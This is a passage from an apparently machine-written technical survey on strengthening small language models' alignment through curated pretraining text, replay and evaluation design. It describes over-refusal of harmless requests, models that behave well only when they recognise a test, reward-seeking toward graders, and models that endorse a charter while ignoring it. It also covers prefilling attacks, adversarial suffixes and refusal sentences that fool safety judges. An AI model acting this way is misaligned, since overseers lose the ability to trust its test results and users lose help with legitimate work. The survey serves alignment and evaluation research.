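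Forgetting alone doesn't explain the last row either, because both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, and the question-and-answer model gained ten points from data that had nothing to do with animals. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to help a model write the kind of answer the grader rewards. The comparison has no third model trained without animal data, so it can't show whether either kind of animal training still had an effect at the end.

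This comparison started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that doing instruction tuning first may explain why their effect faded while the one in the 6.9B study survived post-training. This is probably not the full explanation, because supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced the effect in their separate experiment that started from the base model. Reinforcement learning for general answer quality did not greatly reduce it. The amount of synthetic text relative to pretraining may matter more than the order, since Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many synthetic tokens on a model with much less pretraining.

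Although other effects faded, the model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference was still significant after instruction tuning.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why small additions disappear first. It uses "elasticity" for a model's tendency to keep the behaviour it learned in pretraining and to return to it during further training.

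The argument starts from the idea that a language model is a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits, so lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training data better. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best by prioritizing the largest. If the model is then trained on another dataset, its compression of the smallest one worsens the most.

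Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on each spring, so a weak spring stretches further than a stiff one. In their formula, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i}).$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from that dataset. The product is the same for every dataset, so if one dataset is a thousandth the size of another, $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about a thousand times as large for the smaller one.

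This applies equally to a short stage of continued pretraining, though people usually cite it as a weakness of fine-tuning. Using the pretraining loss doesn't make the effects of a small dataset as durable as those of a large one. Suppose a model has trained on 6 trillion tokens of general text, 500 million tokens of curated documents and 50 million tokens of fine-tuning examples. A little further training would move it ten times as far from the fine-tuning examples as from the documents, and 12,000 times as far from the documents as from the general text.

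The formula is at best a rough guide. It assumes the model learned all the datasets together, so it can't explain why the same safety text protected refusals when it came last but not when it came first. It also doesn't account for what the new data is about. In the ship-dispatching experiments, 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents because they directly concerned the same decision. The formula also predicts that the effects of training on the animal documents should last better than those of training on the questions and answers, because the documents had 27 times as many tokens, yet only the model trained on documents declined.

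### Replay

The most common remedy is replay. If a share $\rho$ of the new training consists of old text, the first-order change in the old loss becomes

$$-\eta\left[(1-\rho)\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \rho\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert^2\right].$$

The second term in the bracket always counteracts forgetting. It grows as the model forgets, because the old gradient gets larger, so a small share of replay can be enough to stop the decline. Faroz cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which 1% to 5% replay was enough.

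Replay can also help a model learn the new text. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150M-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target subject. Mixing general web text into the final stage helped the models learn the subject as well as 1.09 to 1.87 times the target data would have without replay. They suggest that replay makes the first steps of the new stage more stable and reduces overfitting to a small collection.

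They then continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, about the size of a curated alignment corpus. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they replayed text from a public web collection instead. Replay improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to two percentage points, and a range of replay shares worked. They did not measure how much the model forgot.

Replay requires extra computation. If the amount of new text is held constant, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, where $\rho$ is the share of replayed data. That means about 5% more steps for a 5% share and twice as many for the 50% share in the study by Tice and colleagues. Replay helped most when the target subject was rare in pretraining, and it stopped helping when pretraining had already included most of the target data.

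### Learning rates

Developers usually lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining. A model learns little from new text at that rate, so developers normally begin continued pretraining by raising the rate again, which is called rewarming, and then lower it gradually. For the 125M model, Faroz raised the rate to 0.0001 over the first tenth of training and then reduced it along a cosine curve.

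Rewarming the learning rate increases forgetting, because both terms that cause forgetting in the derivation above grow with the rate. It also seems to make learning less efficient. Kotha and Liang compared ordinary fine-tuning, which used a fresh optimizer and a rewarmed rate, with a single continuous schedule that kept the rate high until the last 10% of training and introduced the target data in that final stretch. To match the continuous schedule, fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 times as much instruction data, 6.4 times as much mathematics data and almost 10 times as much code.

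They think the gain probably comes from avoiding the restart, although the two methods' learning rate schedules also had different shapes. On this evidence, a developer should start from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, along with its optimizer state, which records recent gradients, but few developers release both. If only the finished model is available, a lower peak learning rate is the simplest way to limit forgetting, though the model then learns less from the new text.

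### Adapters and merging

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the full matrix. This saves memory, and many people hope it also limits forgetting.

Li and Lee tested that hope in their Chinese experiment. The table gives results on Chinese prompts.

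| Training of Llama 2 7B Chat | Replies in Chinese | Toxic output | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.22% | 10% |
| All weights | 84% | 5.74% | 55% |
| LoRA, low learning rate | 29% | 0.79% | 24% |
| LoRA, ten times higher | 91% | 7.97% | 62% |

At the low learning rate, the adapter preserved most of the safety behaviour, but the model learned much less of the habit of answering in Chinese. When the rate was high enough for the model to learn that habit, toxicity was worse than with full training. Freezing the first or last ten layers did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues also used LoRA, and their models still lost most of their safety behaviour. Tests of whether adapters prevent forgetting should therefore compare models that have learned the new material equally well.

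Another option that takes little compute is to average the model's weights from before and after training. Harmon and colleagues found this unreliable. Averaging the 7B code model with its base version produced a model worse than either one. Specialised training had changed the weights by an amount equal to 87% of their original size, so the two models were too different to combine. For a reasoning model whose weights had changed by only 1.8%, averaging helped slightly. A short curated stage probably also changes the weights only a little, so averaging may be worth trying there.

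### Repeating safety data during fine-tuning

The strongest results come from repeating some safety data while the model learns its new task. Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 arithmetic problems, or 5% of the task data. One of their methods applies the derivation directly. It computes the gradient on the safety examples, and if the task gradient opposes it, removes the opposing part:

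$$g_{\text{task}} \leftarrow g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The new gradient is at right angles to the safety gradient, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged. After arithmetic training, this method cut the success rate of harmful requests from 66.0% to 0.9%. Dark experience replay, which trains the model to reproduce the safe model's original outputs on the stored examples, cut the rate to 0.5%. A method that uses no stored examples and only discourages changes to important weights left it at 44.8%.

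The share of arithmetic problems solved fell modestly, from 24.8% to about 22%. Over-refusal was a bigger problem. In a harder test, where 10% of the user's data was harmful, the model with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the opposing part of the gradient also worked less well in this test because the harmful examples directly contradicted the safety data, and 16.6% of harmful requests succeeded.

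Simple mixing helped less in the three-stage test by Guo and colleagues. With 10% safety data in each stage, Llama's safety score fell from 91.4 to 64.8, compared with 43.6 without the safety data. Three rounds of training, a learning rate four times as high and a broader safety score could all explain the weaker result. Their method estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter for safety and keeps task updates out of them. It also runs a short repair when refusals drop. With this method, the safety score ended at 85.2, and each training step took about 18% longer.

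Both groups repeated examples of safe answers, and neither tested whether repeating curated documents would preserve what the model had learned from them. The method also depends on whoever fine-tunes the model to include the examples. A developer who releases a small model could make this easier by publishing a set of safety examples with the weights. The set can be small. When Alssum and colleagues cut theirs from 250 examples to 50, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even with harmful examples in the user's data.

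## Telling a change in register from a gain in robustness

Most experiments on curated text count refusals, ask multiple-choice questions or have another language model grade the replies. All three scores can improve when only the model's register has changed. The model may word its replies more carefully, or have learned which answer sounds aligned, and otherwise act as before. A robust model continues to behave well in new formats, under pressure and after further training. Curated text makes a change in register easy to mistake for a gain in robustness, because a model trained on thousands of articles about responsible AI learns how such articles sound, whatever else it learns from them.

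### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and 68.6% of its replies were harmful. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Each model's weights were the same with and without the added opening. A base model learns in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

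Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin. Suppose a harmful reply $h$ to a prompt $x$ has a first token $h_1$ and a remainder $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training brings the probability of starting a harmful reply close to zero, the probability of producing a complete one is also close to zero, even if the model would always finish a harmful reply it had started. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They compared aligned models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful replies and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens.

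Ordinary training does little to change anything deeper. People don't write example answers that begin by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely affects what it does after one. *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, still describes the safety training of current models this way.

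A keyword count of refusals looks at exactly this part of the reply.

### Refusals and harm in the 1B model

The safety-text experiment by Lu and colleagues shows what such a count can miss. Their phrase detector checked only the first 300 characters of replies that were at most 64 tokens long. They also scored longer replies with this detector and with WildGuard, a trained classifier, as a check. The table gives the protection from the safety text under each method, in percentage points, for these longer replies. The last row covers harmless or borderline requests that merely sound alarming.

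| Requests | Stock phrases | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| BeaverTails (harmful) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| XSTest (harmful) | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| OR-Bench (harmful) | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| OR-Bench (harmless or borderline) | 13.5 | 12.8 |

The two methods mostly agree, although more than half of the small effect on AdvBench disappears. The copy trained on safety text did keep more of its refusals, but it kept the most on requests that a model should usually answer.

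What a developer wants is a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart. A simple measure is the gap between the refusal rates,

$$D = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}.$$

On OR-Bench, the safety text preserved 9.8 points of refusal on harmful requests and 12.8 on the others, so its effect on $D$ was $9.8 - 12.8 = -3.0$ points. The text preserved a general tendency to refuse but did not make the model's refusals more selective. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and WildGuard's ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' replies were.

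These models' lack of general knowledge may be part of the reason. After DPO, both copies scored about 25% on a four-option general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing. When a model at that level fails to refuse, its answer may contain nothing dangerous, but a refusal count still records it as a failure.

The result on Pythia 1B is more encouraging, because the safety text again preserved refusals of harmful requests, but both copies refused about 38% of the harmless or borderline ones. Safety text can apparently preserve refusals selectively, at least in that less closely matched comparison.

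### Familiar questions and biased judges

Multiple-choice questions can mislead when the training documents took their plots from the same questions, because the model may recognise the answer. OpenAI compared training on documents with opposite content and found a gap on such questions that mostly disappeared in chat and agentic tests.

Even the scoring method can determine the result. Lu and colleagues tested their six copies for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They scored agreement in three ways: from the probabilities of the answers as plain text, from the same probabilities in chat format, and from replies the model wrote itself. Any one of these methods alone would have given them a finding to report, but the ranking of the copies changed with the method, so they drew no conclusion about sycophancy.

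Open-ended replies avoid these problems but need a judge, usually another language model. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges respond to what a reply contains or to how it sounds. They added a fixed sentence or short passage before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. The replies themselves were unaltered, so any change of verdict was the judge's mistake. They tried nine additions on eight judges.

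Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, but certain added sentences seriously misled some judges. A short refusal placed before the unchanged harmful text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A preface about a university course flipped 12.3% of the verdicts of Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation. A judge that only matched keywords did worst, labelling every innocent refusal "unsafe" when it began with a sentence announcing the requested information.

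Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or some ethical reflection, flipped about 2% of verdicts on the two vulnerable judges and at most 0.6% on the other language models. That is too little to explain a 20-point gain from curated text, but it could explain a gain of one or two points. Stock refusals are the greater danger. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful replies, $w$ the share of those that open with a refusal phrase, and $f$ the rate at which that phrase fools the judge. The judge then reports

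$$\hat{h} = h\,(1 - wf).$$

Suppose 40% of a model's replies are harmful. If training on curated text made the model start each of these with a refusal but changed nothing else, a judge with $f = 0.199$ would label 32% of replies harmful.

Style seems to affect a judge model's comparisons between two replies more than its verdicts on single replies. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that apologetic wording can shift a judge's safety preferences by up to 98%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators on the same sample.

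*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, adds that judges may favour output resembling their own. This is a particular concern when the same language model writes the curated documents and grades the result, as in the animal-welfare experiment.

Better grading instructions help a good deal. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt with instructions to ignore tone and framing and to grade only usable harmful content. The added refusal then flipped 1.7% of its verdicts instead of 19.9%. A longer prompt had already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail, so a warning alone wasn't enough.

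### Endorsing a charter and ignoring it

Even a perfect judge would be misled by a model that says the right things but acts badly. The clearest example comes from Baines and colleagues, who studied two versions of the 110B GLM-4.5-Air, both trained on documents about the shipping charter. One was then fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, while 2% of the other's fine-tuning examples favoured profit.

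The researchers gave both models a multiple-choice quiz on the charter, with 14 questions on each of the seven rules. They also asked how the model would choose a crew and counted the criteria it mentioned. Finally, they asked about ordinary situations, such as whether to order from a cheaper supplier or from the one next in line under a fairness policy. The two models gave nearly the same answers throughout and claimed to put rules before profit about equally often. But in the task itself, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

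Any evaluation based on asking a model about its values has this weakness, however many questions it includes. The test has to make the model choose between options when picking the good one means giving something up.

### Measuring style and conduct separately

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model wrote separately from how it behaved. The researchers wanted the model to learn something useful from flawed training data without also learning the data's faults. They used the 120B base version of Nemotron 3 Super, which is much larger than a small language model.

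The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on 300 million tokens of documents about it, plus 300 million tokens of replay data. The documents explained that the token marks a "quarantine" context, where AI systems may misbehave for research purposes, and that they behave well everywhere else. After general instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial or sporting advice, with a system prompt that included the token and stated that the model was in quarantine.

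In four versions of this data, the bad advice also had a harmless style: German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose or poetry. The researchers then tested the model without the token in the prompt. A language detector checked for German, a simple program checked for capitals, and language-model judges checked for Shakespearean prose and poetry. Separate tests measured misalignment.

The styles carried over to ordinary prompts, but much of the misbehaviour did not. On new requests for advice, misalignment was 0.21, against 0.49 for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but no documents. On six tests outside that domain, misalignment fell from 0.41 to 0.17. A model's register can therefore change independently of its conduct.

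Inoculation prompting did as well or better, and it takes much less compute because it needs no extra pretraining. The developer fine-tunes the model with a system prompt describing it as an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, and leaves the prompt out afterwards. This gave lower misalignment on advice and about the same rate elsewhere, and capitals and poetry carried over better.

The control experiments are the most useful part for anyone testing curated text. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote documents in which the special context had nothing to do with misbehaviour. In that context, the AI related every question to baking in one set of documents, brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in another, and behaved as usual in a third. These documents lowered misalignment by an average of 9 points on advice and 13 on the other tests, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about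 unsafe behaviour. So on the other tests, roughly two-thirds of the gain also appeared with documents that never mentioned unsafe behaviour in the special context.

The method was also unreliable. It had no consistent effect on a 30B model from the same family. On the 550B model, it lowered misalignment outside the advice domain but not noticeably within it, and the documents about harmless behaviour worked about as well. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion.

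### A test with five arms

Separating these effects takes more than one control group. Five copies of the same base checkpoint would be enough for a first answer:

1. One copy gets no extra text.
2. One continues pretraining on neutral text, such as ordinary web pages.
3. One continues on text with the same topic and register as the curated text, but without the desired conduct.
4. One continues on the curated text.
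5. One continues on neutral text and gets the curated content during SFT, rewritten as conversations.

All five copies get the same total amount of SFT, with neutral conversations making up the difference. Every copy that continues pretraining uses the same number of tokens.

The matched text is the hardest part to write. In the original story, an AI reports a security flaw even though an audit will follow. The matched version could describe the same AI, flaw and audit in the same tone, but end before the AI decides whether to report the flaw. Documents that show the opposite behavior are easier to write, but they aren't neutral, because they may push the model the other way.

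If $s$ is the score of each copy, the total gain splits into four parts:

$$s_{\text{curated}} - s_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{neutral}} - s_{\text{none}})}_{\text{extra training}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{matched}} - s_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{register or salience}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{SFT}} - s_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{curated}} - s_{\text{SFT}})}_{\text{stage of delivery}}$$

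The numbers below are invented. They show the share of cases in which each copy behaves well, first on plain questions and then in a task where behaving well has a downside.

| Copy (invented data) | Plain questions | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 50% | 30% |
| Neutral text | 53% | 32% |
| Matched topic and register | 68% | 34% |
| Curated content in SFT | 74% | 40% |
| Curated text in continued pretraining | 78% | 46% |

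On plain questions, the total gain is 28 points, of which extra training accounts for 3, register or salience for 15, content for 6 and the stage of delivery for 4. Under pressure, the total gain is 16 points, with 2 each from extra training and register or salience, and 6 each from content and the stage of delivery. A developer who compared only the top and bottom rows on plain questions would credit the curated text with all 28 points, though more than half came from its topic and tone. Under pressure, 12 of the 16 points come from the content and from teaching it early.

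The split assumes that topic and tone have the same effect in SFT as in continued pretraining. A sixth copy with the matched text in SFT would test that. If the stage effect is negative, the developer should put the material in SFT and skip the extra stage.

No experiment on small models has included all five arms, though Lu and colleagues come closest. Their normative text, which gave almost no protection, shares the safety text's broad subject but only loosely matches harmful scenarios and critiques. They also didn't give any of the model copies the safety text during SFT.

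### Putting the behaviour under strain

The pressure column stands for several tests, each of which can expose a different weakness.

New question formats come first because they take little work to test. O'Brien and colleagues used an open-ended version of the multiple-choice questions by Tice and colleagues. Formatting instructions can also affect the results. In a reinforcement learning experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models to give risky advice while following rules such as avoiding exclamation marks. When they later added similar rules to the test questions, misalignment rose in the models trained on the quarantine documents but hardly changed in those trained with inoculation prompting. A test without the added rules would have made the documents look more effective than they were.

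Evaluations should also vary the system prompt. In the fine-tuning experiment, telling the model in the system prompt it was in "simulation mode", without the special token, raised misalignment outside the advice domain from 0.17 to 0.33. The same prompt had no such effect before the risky-advice training.

Raising the penalty for good behaviour step by step shows whether a model's preference for it is firm, or weak and decisive only when nothing is at stake. The shipping task does this with increasingly expensive crews. For a small model, the penalty could be lost points in a game, a failed unit test or an annoyed user. The results at each penalty level are more informative than the average, since two models with the same average can behave completely differently at the highest penalty.

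Pressure over several turns is harder to score. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* grades each message with all the earlier ones, because a model can give way gradually without any single reply looking bad. Persistent users are common, and after SFT, constitutional midtraining at 120B no longer had an advantage against a user who pushed back. A small model may also lose track of a long conversation, so the test should include harmless conversations of the same length as a comparison.

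Benign fine-tuning tests whether the behaviour survives ordinary use. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on three harmless tasks. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after arithmetic. The rate for the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B never rose above 3%. Testing one task on one model is therefore a poor basis for calling a method durable. When Qi and colleagues used a training loss that discouraged changes to the first five tokens of each reply, Llama's rates stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. This is further evidence that much of its safety depended on those tokens.

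Attacks that get past the opening words of a reply test this directly. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the reply supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
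| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model refused almost every direct request before this training, so an ordinary refusal test would have shown no improvement. The training slightly lowered its win rate on general instructions, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It did not make the model safe from deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

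In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO also suppressed later parts of unsafe responses more strongly than standard DPO did, by a factor of 2.7 between the 20th and 100th tokens. The problem is still common in released models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open models of 3 to 235 billion parameters and eight commercial ones, warns about services that let users write the start of a reply.

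Li, Tang and colleagues have the best result on this kind of test among the studies of curated text. Using their safety labels in pretraining as well as in SFT more than halved the success rate of prefilling attacks, which a change of tone alone could hardly do. Lu and colleagues' safety text might have a similar effect, because it contains unsafe drafts followed by critiques, which resemble the broken-off replies that Qi and colleagues used, but nobody has reported prefilling results for it.

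### Why error bars over prompts are not enough

Most published error bars, like those in the 6.9B study, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. With $n$ training runs and $m$ prompts for each, the squared standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{nm}.$$

More prompts shrink the second term, but the first shrinks only with more runs.

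The shipping experiments show how large the first term can be. Baines and colleagues trained four 27B control models on different amounts of ordinary text, with no documents about the charter, and then gave them the same ambiguous fine-tuning. The models followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, with no steady trend as the amount of text grew. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so the usual error bar would be less than two points either way, but the standard deviation across the four models is about 8 points. Some of that spread may come from the amount of text, but most of it looks like chance.

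With the charter documents, the 27B model reached 75%, far outside this range. Smaller effects, such as its 11-point gain on the rules that fine-tuning left out, are less certain. If those scores vary as much, two runs of the same training recipe could easily differ by 11 points.

For each text, Lu and colleagues repeated only the last training stages with three random seeds, starting each time from the same continued-pretraining run. Their error bars therefore don't include chance variation in continued pretraining, the stage they were studying. The similar result on Pythia makes chance a less likely explanation.

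Averages over runs can be more misleading for reinforcement learning, because misalignment may spread in some runs but not in others, and the average matches neither outcome. In one experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, only one set of documents prevented misalignment from spreading in every run. Each of the other sets failed at least once, as did inoculation prompting.

Repeating runs is practical with small models. In the invented five-arm example, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two arms with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/n}$, or 4.2 points with one run and 1.5 with eight. The 4-point stage effect on plain questions would be indistinguishable from noise with one run per arm and fairly clear with eight.

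### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, as OpenAI warned about its own experiment. Documents about AI behaviour describe audits, monitoring and tempting scenarios in detail, so training on them could teach a model to recognise an evaluation.

Another post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a related problem called reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader will reward. Training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

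Another invented example shows the size of the possible error. Suppose a model behaves well 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 65% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, its score is

$$0.5 \times 95 + 0.5 \times 65 = 80.$$

If training on curated documents raises how often the model recognizes a test to 90%, its test score rises 12 points to 92. Users still get good behaviour 65% of the time, because their requests don't look like tests.

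A 1B model is unlikely to reason about graders, but it could still behave better in tests than elsewhere if it associates good behaviour with features that tests share, such as two labelled options or a statement in the prompt that it is an AI. One way to check is to run each scenario with and without such cues and compare the gains. Another is to start from real conversations, as OpenAI did when it had its models write the last turn of ChatGPT exchanges that had tended to produce deception. For models that reason in writing, checking the reasoning for mentions of a test can also help. OpenAI warns that documents which make alignment more prominent could also make models harder to monitor, but it did not measure whether they do.

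## How model size changes the result

Curated text may affect small models less than large ones, or small models may need it in a different form. The main studies are hard to compare on this point because they differ in text, starting point and test as well as in model size. In the table, "finished" means a released base model that has completed its pretraining, and each effect is relative to the study's own comparison model.

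| Size | Study | Text | Starting point | Curated tokens | Main effect | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | Li, Tang and colleagues | Safety labels in an artificial medical world | Scratch | 2.5 billion | Prefilling succeeds 8% of the time, not 44% | Harmless fine-tuning |
| 1B | Lu and colleagues | Unsafe drafts and critiques | Early checkpoint | 500 million | 8 points less refusal lost in DPO | Reinforcement learning on arithmetic |
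| 1B | Li, Chen and colleagues | Abusive forum posts | Scratch | About 2 billion | Toxicity of 28, not 39, after DPO | DPO |
| 1.7B | Li, Tang and colleagues | Safety labels on web pages | Scratch | 100 billion | Prefilling succeeds 8% of the time, not 18% | Prefilling and adversarial suffixes |
| 1.7B | Minder and colleagues | An assistant's comments on web pages | Scratch | Comments in 10% of documents | 63% fewer successful attacks | Attacks from five safety tests |
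| 1.7B | Maini and colleagues | Rewritten harmful pages, refusals and labels | Scratch | Over 100 billion | 8% of attacks succeed, not 39% | Standard safety tests |
| 4B | Baines and colleagues | Documents about a shipping charter | Finished | 50 million | None | None |
| 6.9B | Tice and colleagues | Case studies of well-behaved AI | Checkpoint at 550 billion tokens | 500 million | 15% misaligned choices, not 35% | SFT and DPO |
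| 6.9B | O'Brien, Casper and colleagues | Web text without dangerous biology | Scratch | – | Less dangerous knowledge | 300 million tokens of harmful fine-tuning |
| 8B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | Reasons for cheese preferences | Finished | – | Values spread to new subjects | Ambiguous fine-tuning |
| 8B | *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Memos and reports on animal welfare | Instruction-tuned | 5 million | 77% on animal questions, not 40% | None |
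| 12B to 110B | Baines and colleagues | Documents about a shipping charter | Finished | 50 to 190 million | Charter followed 65% to 90% of the time, not 22% to 43% | Ambiguous fine-tuning |
| 32B | Li, Wichers and colleagues | Documents about a safety spec | Instruction-tuned | 41 million | 5% misaligned actions, not 48% | Blackmail and sabotage scenarios |
| 120B | Cho and colleagues | Documents about a constitution | Finished | Up to 394 million | 18 points less blackmail | Fine-tuning on arithmetic |

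In the table, every model below 2 billion parameters that benefited was trained from scratch or from an early checkpoint. The smallest finished base model that benefited was the 8B model in the cheese experiment. Comparing small models with large ones therefore also means comparing different starting points. The effect at 1B almost vanished when Lu and colleagues used a late checkpoint, where the relative dose was much lower.

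### A 4B model that did not respond

The shipping task provides the cleanest evidence about size because Baines and colleagues used the same documents and fine-tuning on three sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how often each model followed the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning, with the control's rate in brackets. The token counts include four passes through the documents.

| Tokens of charter documents | 4B | 12B | 27B |
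|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% (12%) | 18% (21%) | – |
| 5 million | 11% (10%) | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) |
| 50 million | 12% (9%) | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) |

Fifty million tokens changed the 12B model's behaviour by 43 points and the 4B model's by 3. The 27B model gained slightly less than the 12B model, so the effect did not keep growing with size.

The 4B model could learn the charter's rules from examples. When all 8,192 fine-tuning examples demonstrated the charter, the model followed it about 95% of the time, almost as often as the larger models. However, it did not apply the rules after training on text about them.

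A stronger preference for profit could have hidden an effect. The 4B control chose the cheapest crew 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the 12B control, so the documents had more to overcome. Comparing odds allows for this. If $c$ is the share of charter choices and $p$ the share of profit choices, the documents multiplied the odds in favour of the charter by

$$\frac{c_{\text{docs}}/p_{\text{docs}}}{c_{\text{control}}/p_{\text{control}}},$$

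which is 1.4 for the 4B model and 7.0 for the 12B model. A sevenfold change would have taken the 4B model to about 40% charter choices, so its starting preference does not explain the result.

The shipping examples also did not erase something the 4B model had already learned to do. Before it saw any of them, it chose the charter's crew 13% of the time and the cheapest crew 9% of the time after charter documents, and 16% and 14% after profit documents. Most of its other answers named a third crew or were unreadable. The 12B model already leaned towards the crew that matched its documents at this point. It chose the charter's crew 38% of the time and the cheapest crew 17% of the time after charter documents, and 24% and 37% after profit documents.

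One result in the full data suggests that the documents did influence the 4B model, although Baines and colleagues conclude that they never did. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the 4B model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time. The other eight 4B models given this fine-tuning had seen fewer charter documents, profit documents or no documents, and they followed the charter 11% to 13% of the time. The 26% comes from a single training run, but the gap is large compared with the spread among the other models. The 4B model may have learned something from the documents that it could use only after fine-tuning on a few examples that favoured the charter.

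### Showing and describing

One possible explanation is that small models learn well from text that shows a behaviour but poorly from text that describes it. In the successful studies at 1B and 1.7B, the text contained the behaviour itself, as critiques, safety verdicts or comments in the assistant's own voice. A memo about shipping clerks is further from the task, because the model has to turn a description of someone else's work into its own decision.

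In Lu and colleagues' 1B model, training on drafts and critiques protected refusals, while training on discussion of how AI systems should behave hardly did. This is the best evidence that the form of the text matters, but the drafts and critiques were about harmful requests, as was the test, so their subject could matter more. Textbook-style lessons also helped somewhat, even though they didn't show any safety behaviour.

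The charter documents also fit the explanation poorly, because about half of them contain a worked example of choosing a crew. The 4B model had therefore read many examples of the behaviour, though in memos and audit reports instead of the task's question-and-answer format. The explanation works only if a small model needs to see the behaviour in roughly the form it will later use. The 6.9B model of Tice and colleagues did learn from stories about other AI systems, but it was trained on ten times as many curated tokens and had much less earlier training.

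### Out-of-context reasoning

To apply the charter documents, a model needs an ability called out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from its training text that the prompt doesn't repeat. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues measured this ability in *Taken out of context* (2023), using the Pangolin experiment mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German and one that replies with a country's calling code. They then asked each model to answer as one of the chatbots, without saying what that chatbot does.

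GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 2% of the time before this training. Training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot raised that to at most 6%, and training on 300 paraphrases instead raised it to 17%. Accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families when the training data also included examples of other chatbots at work.

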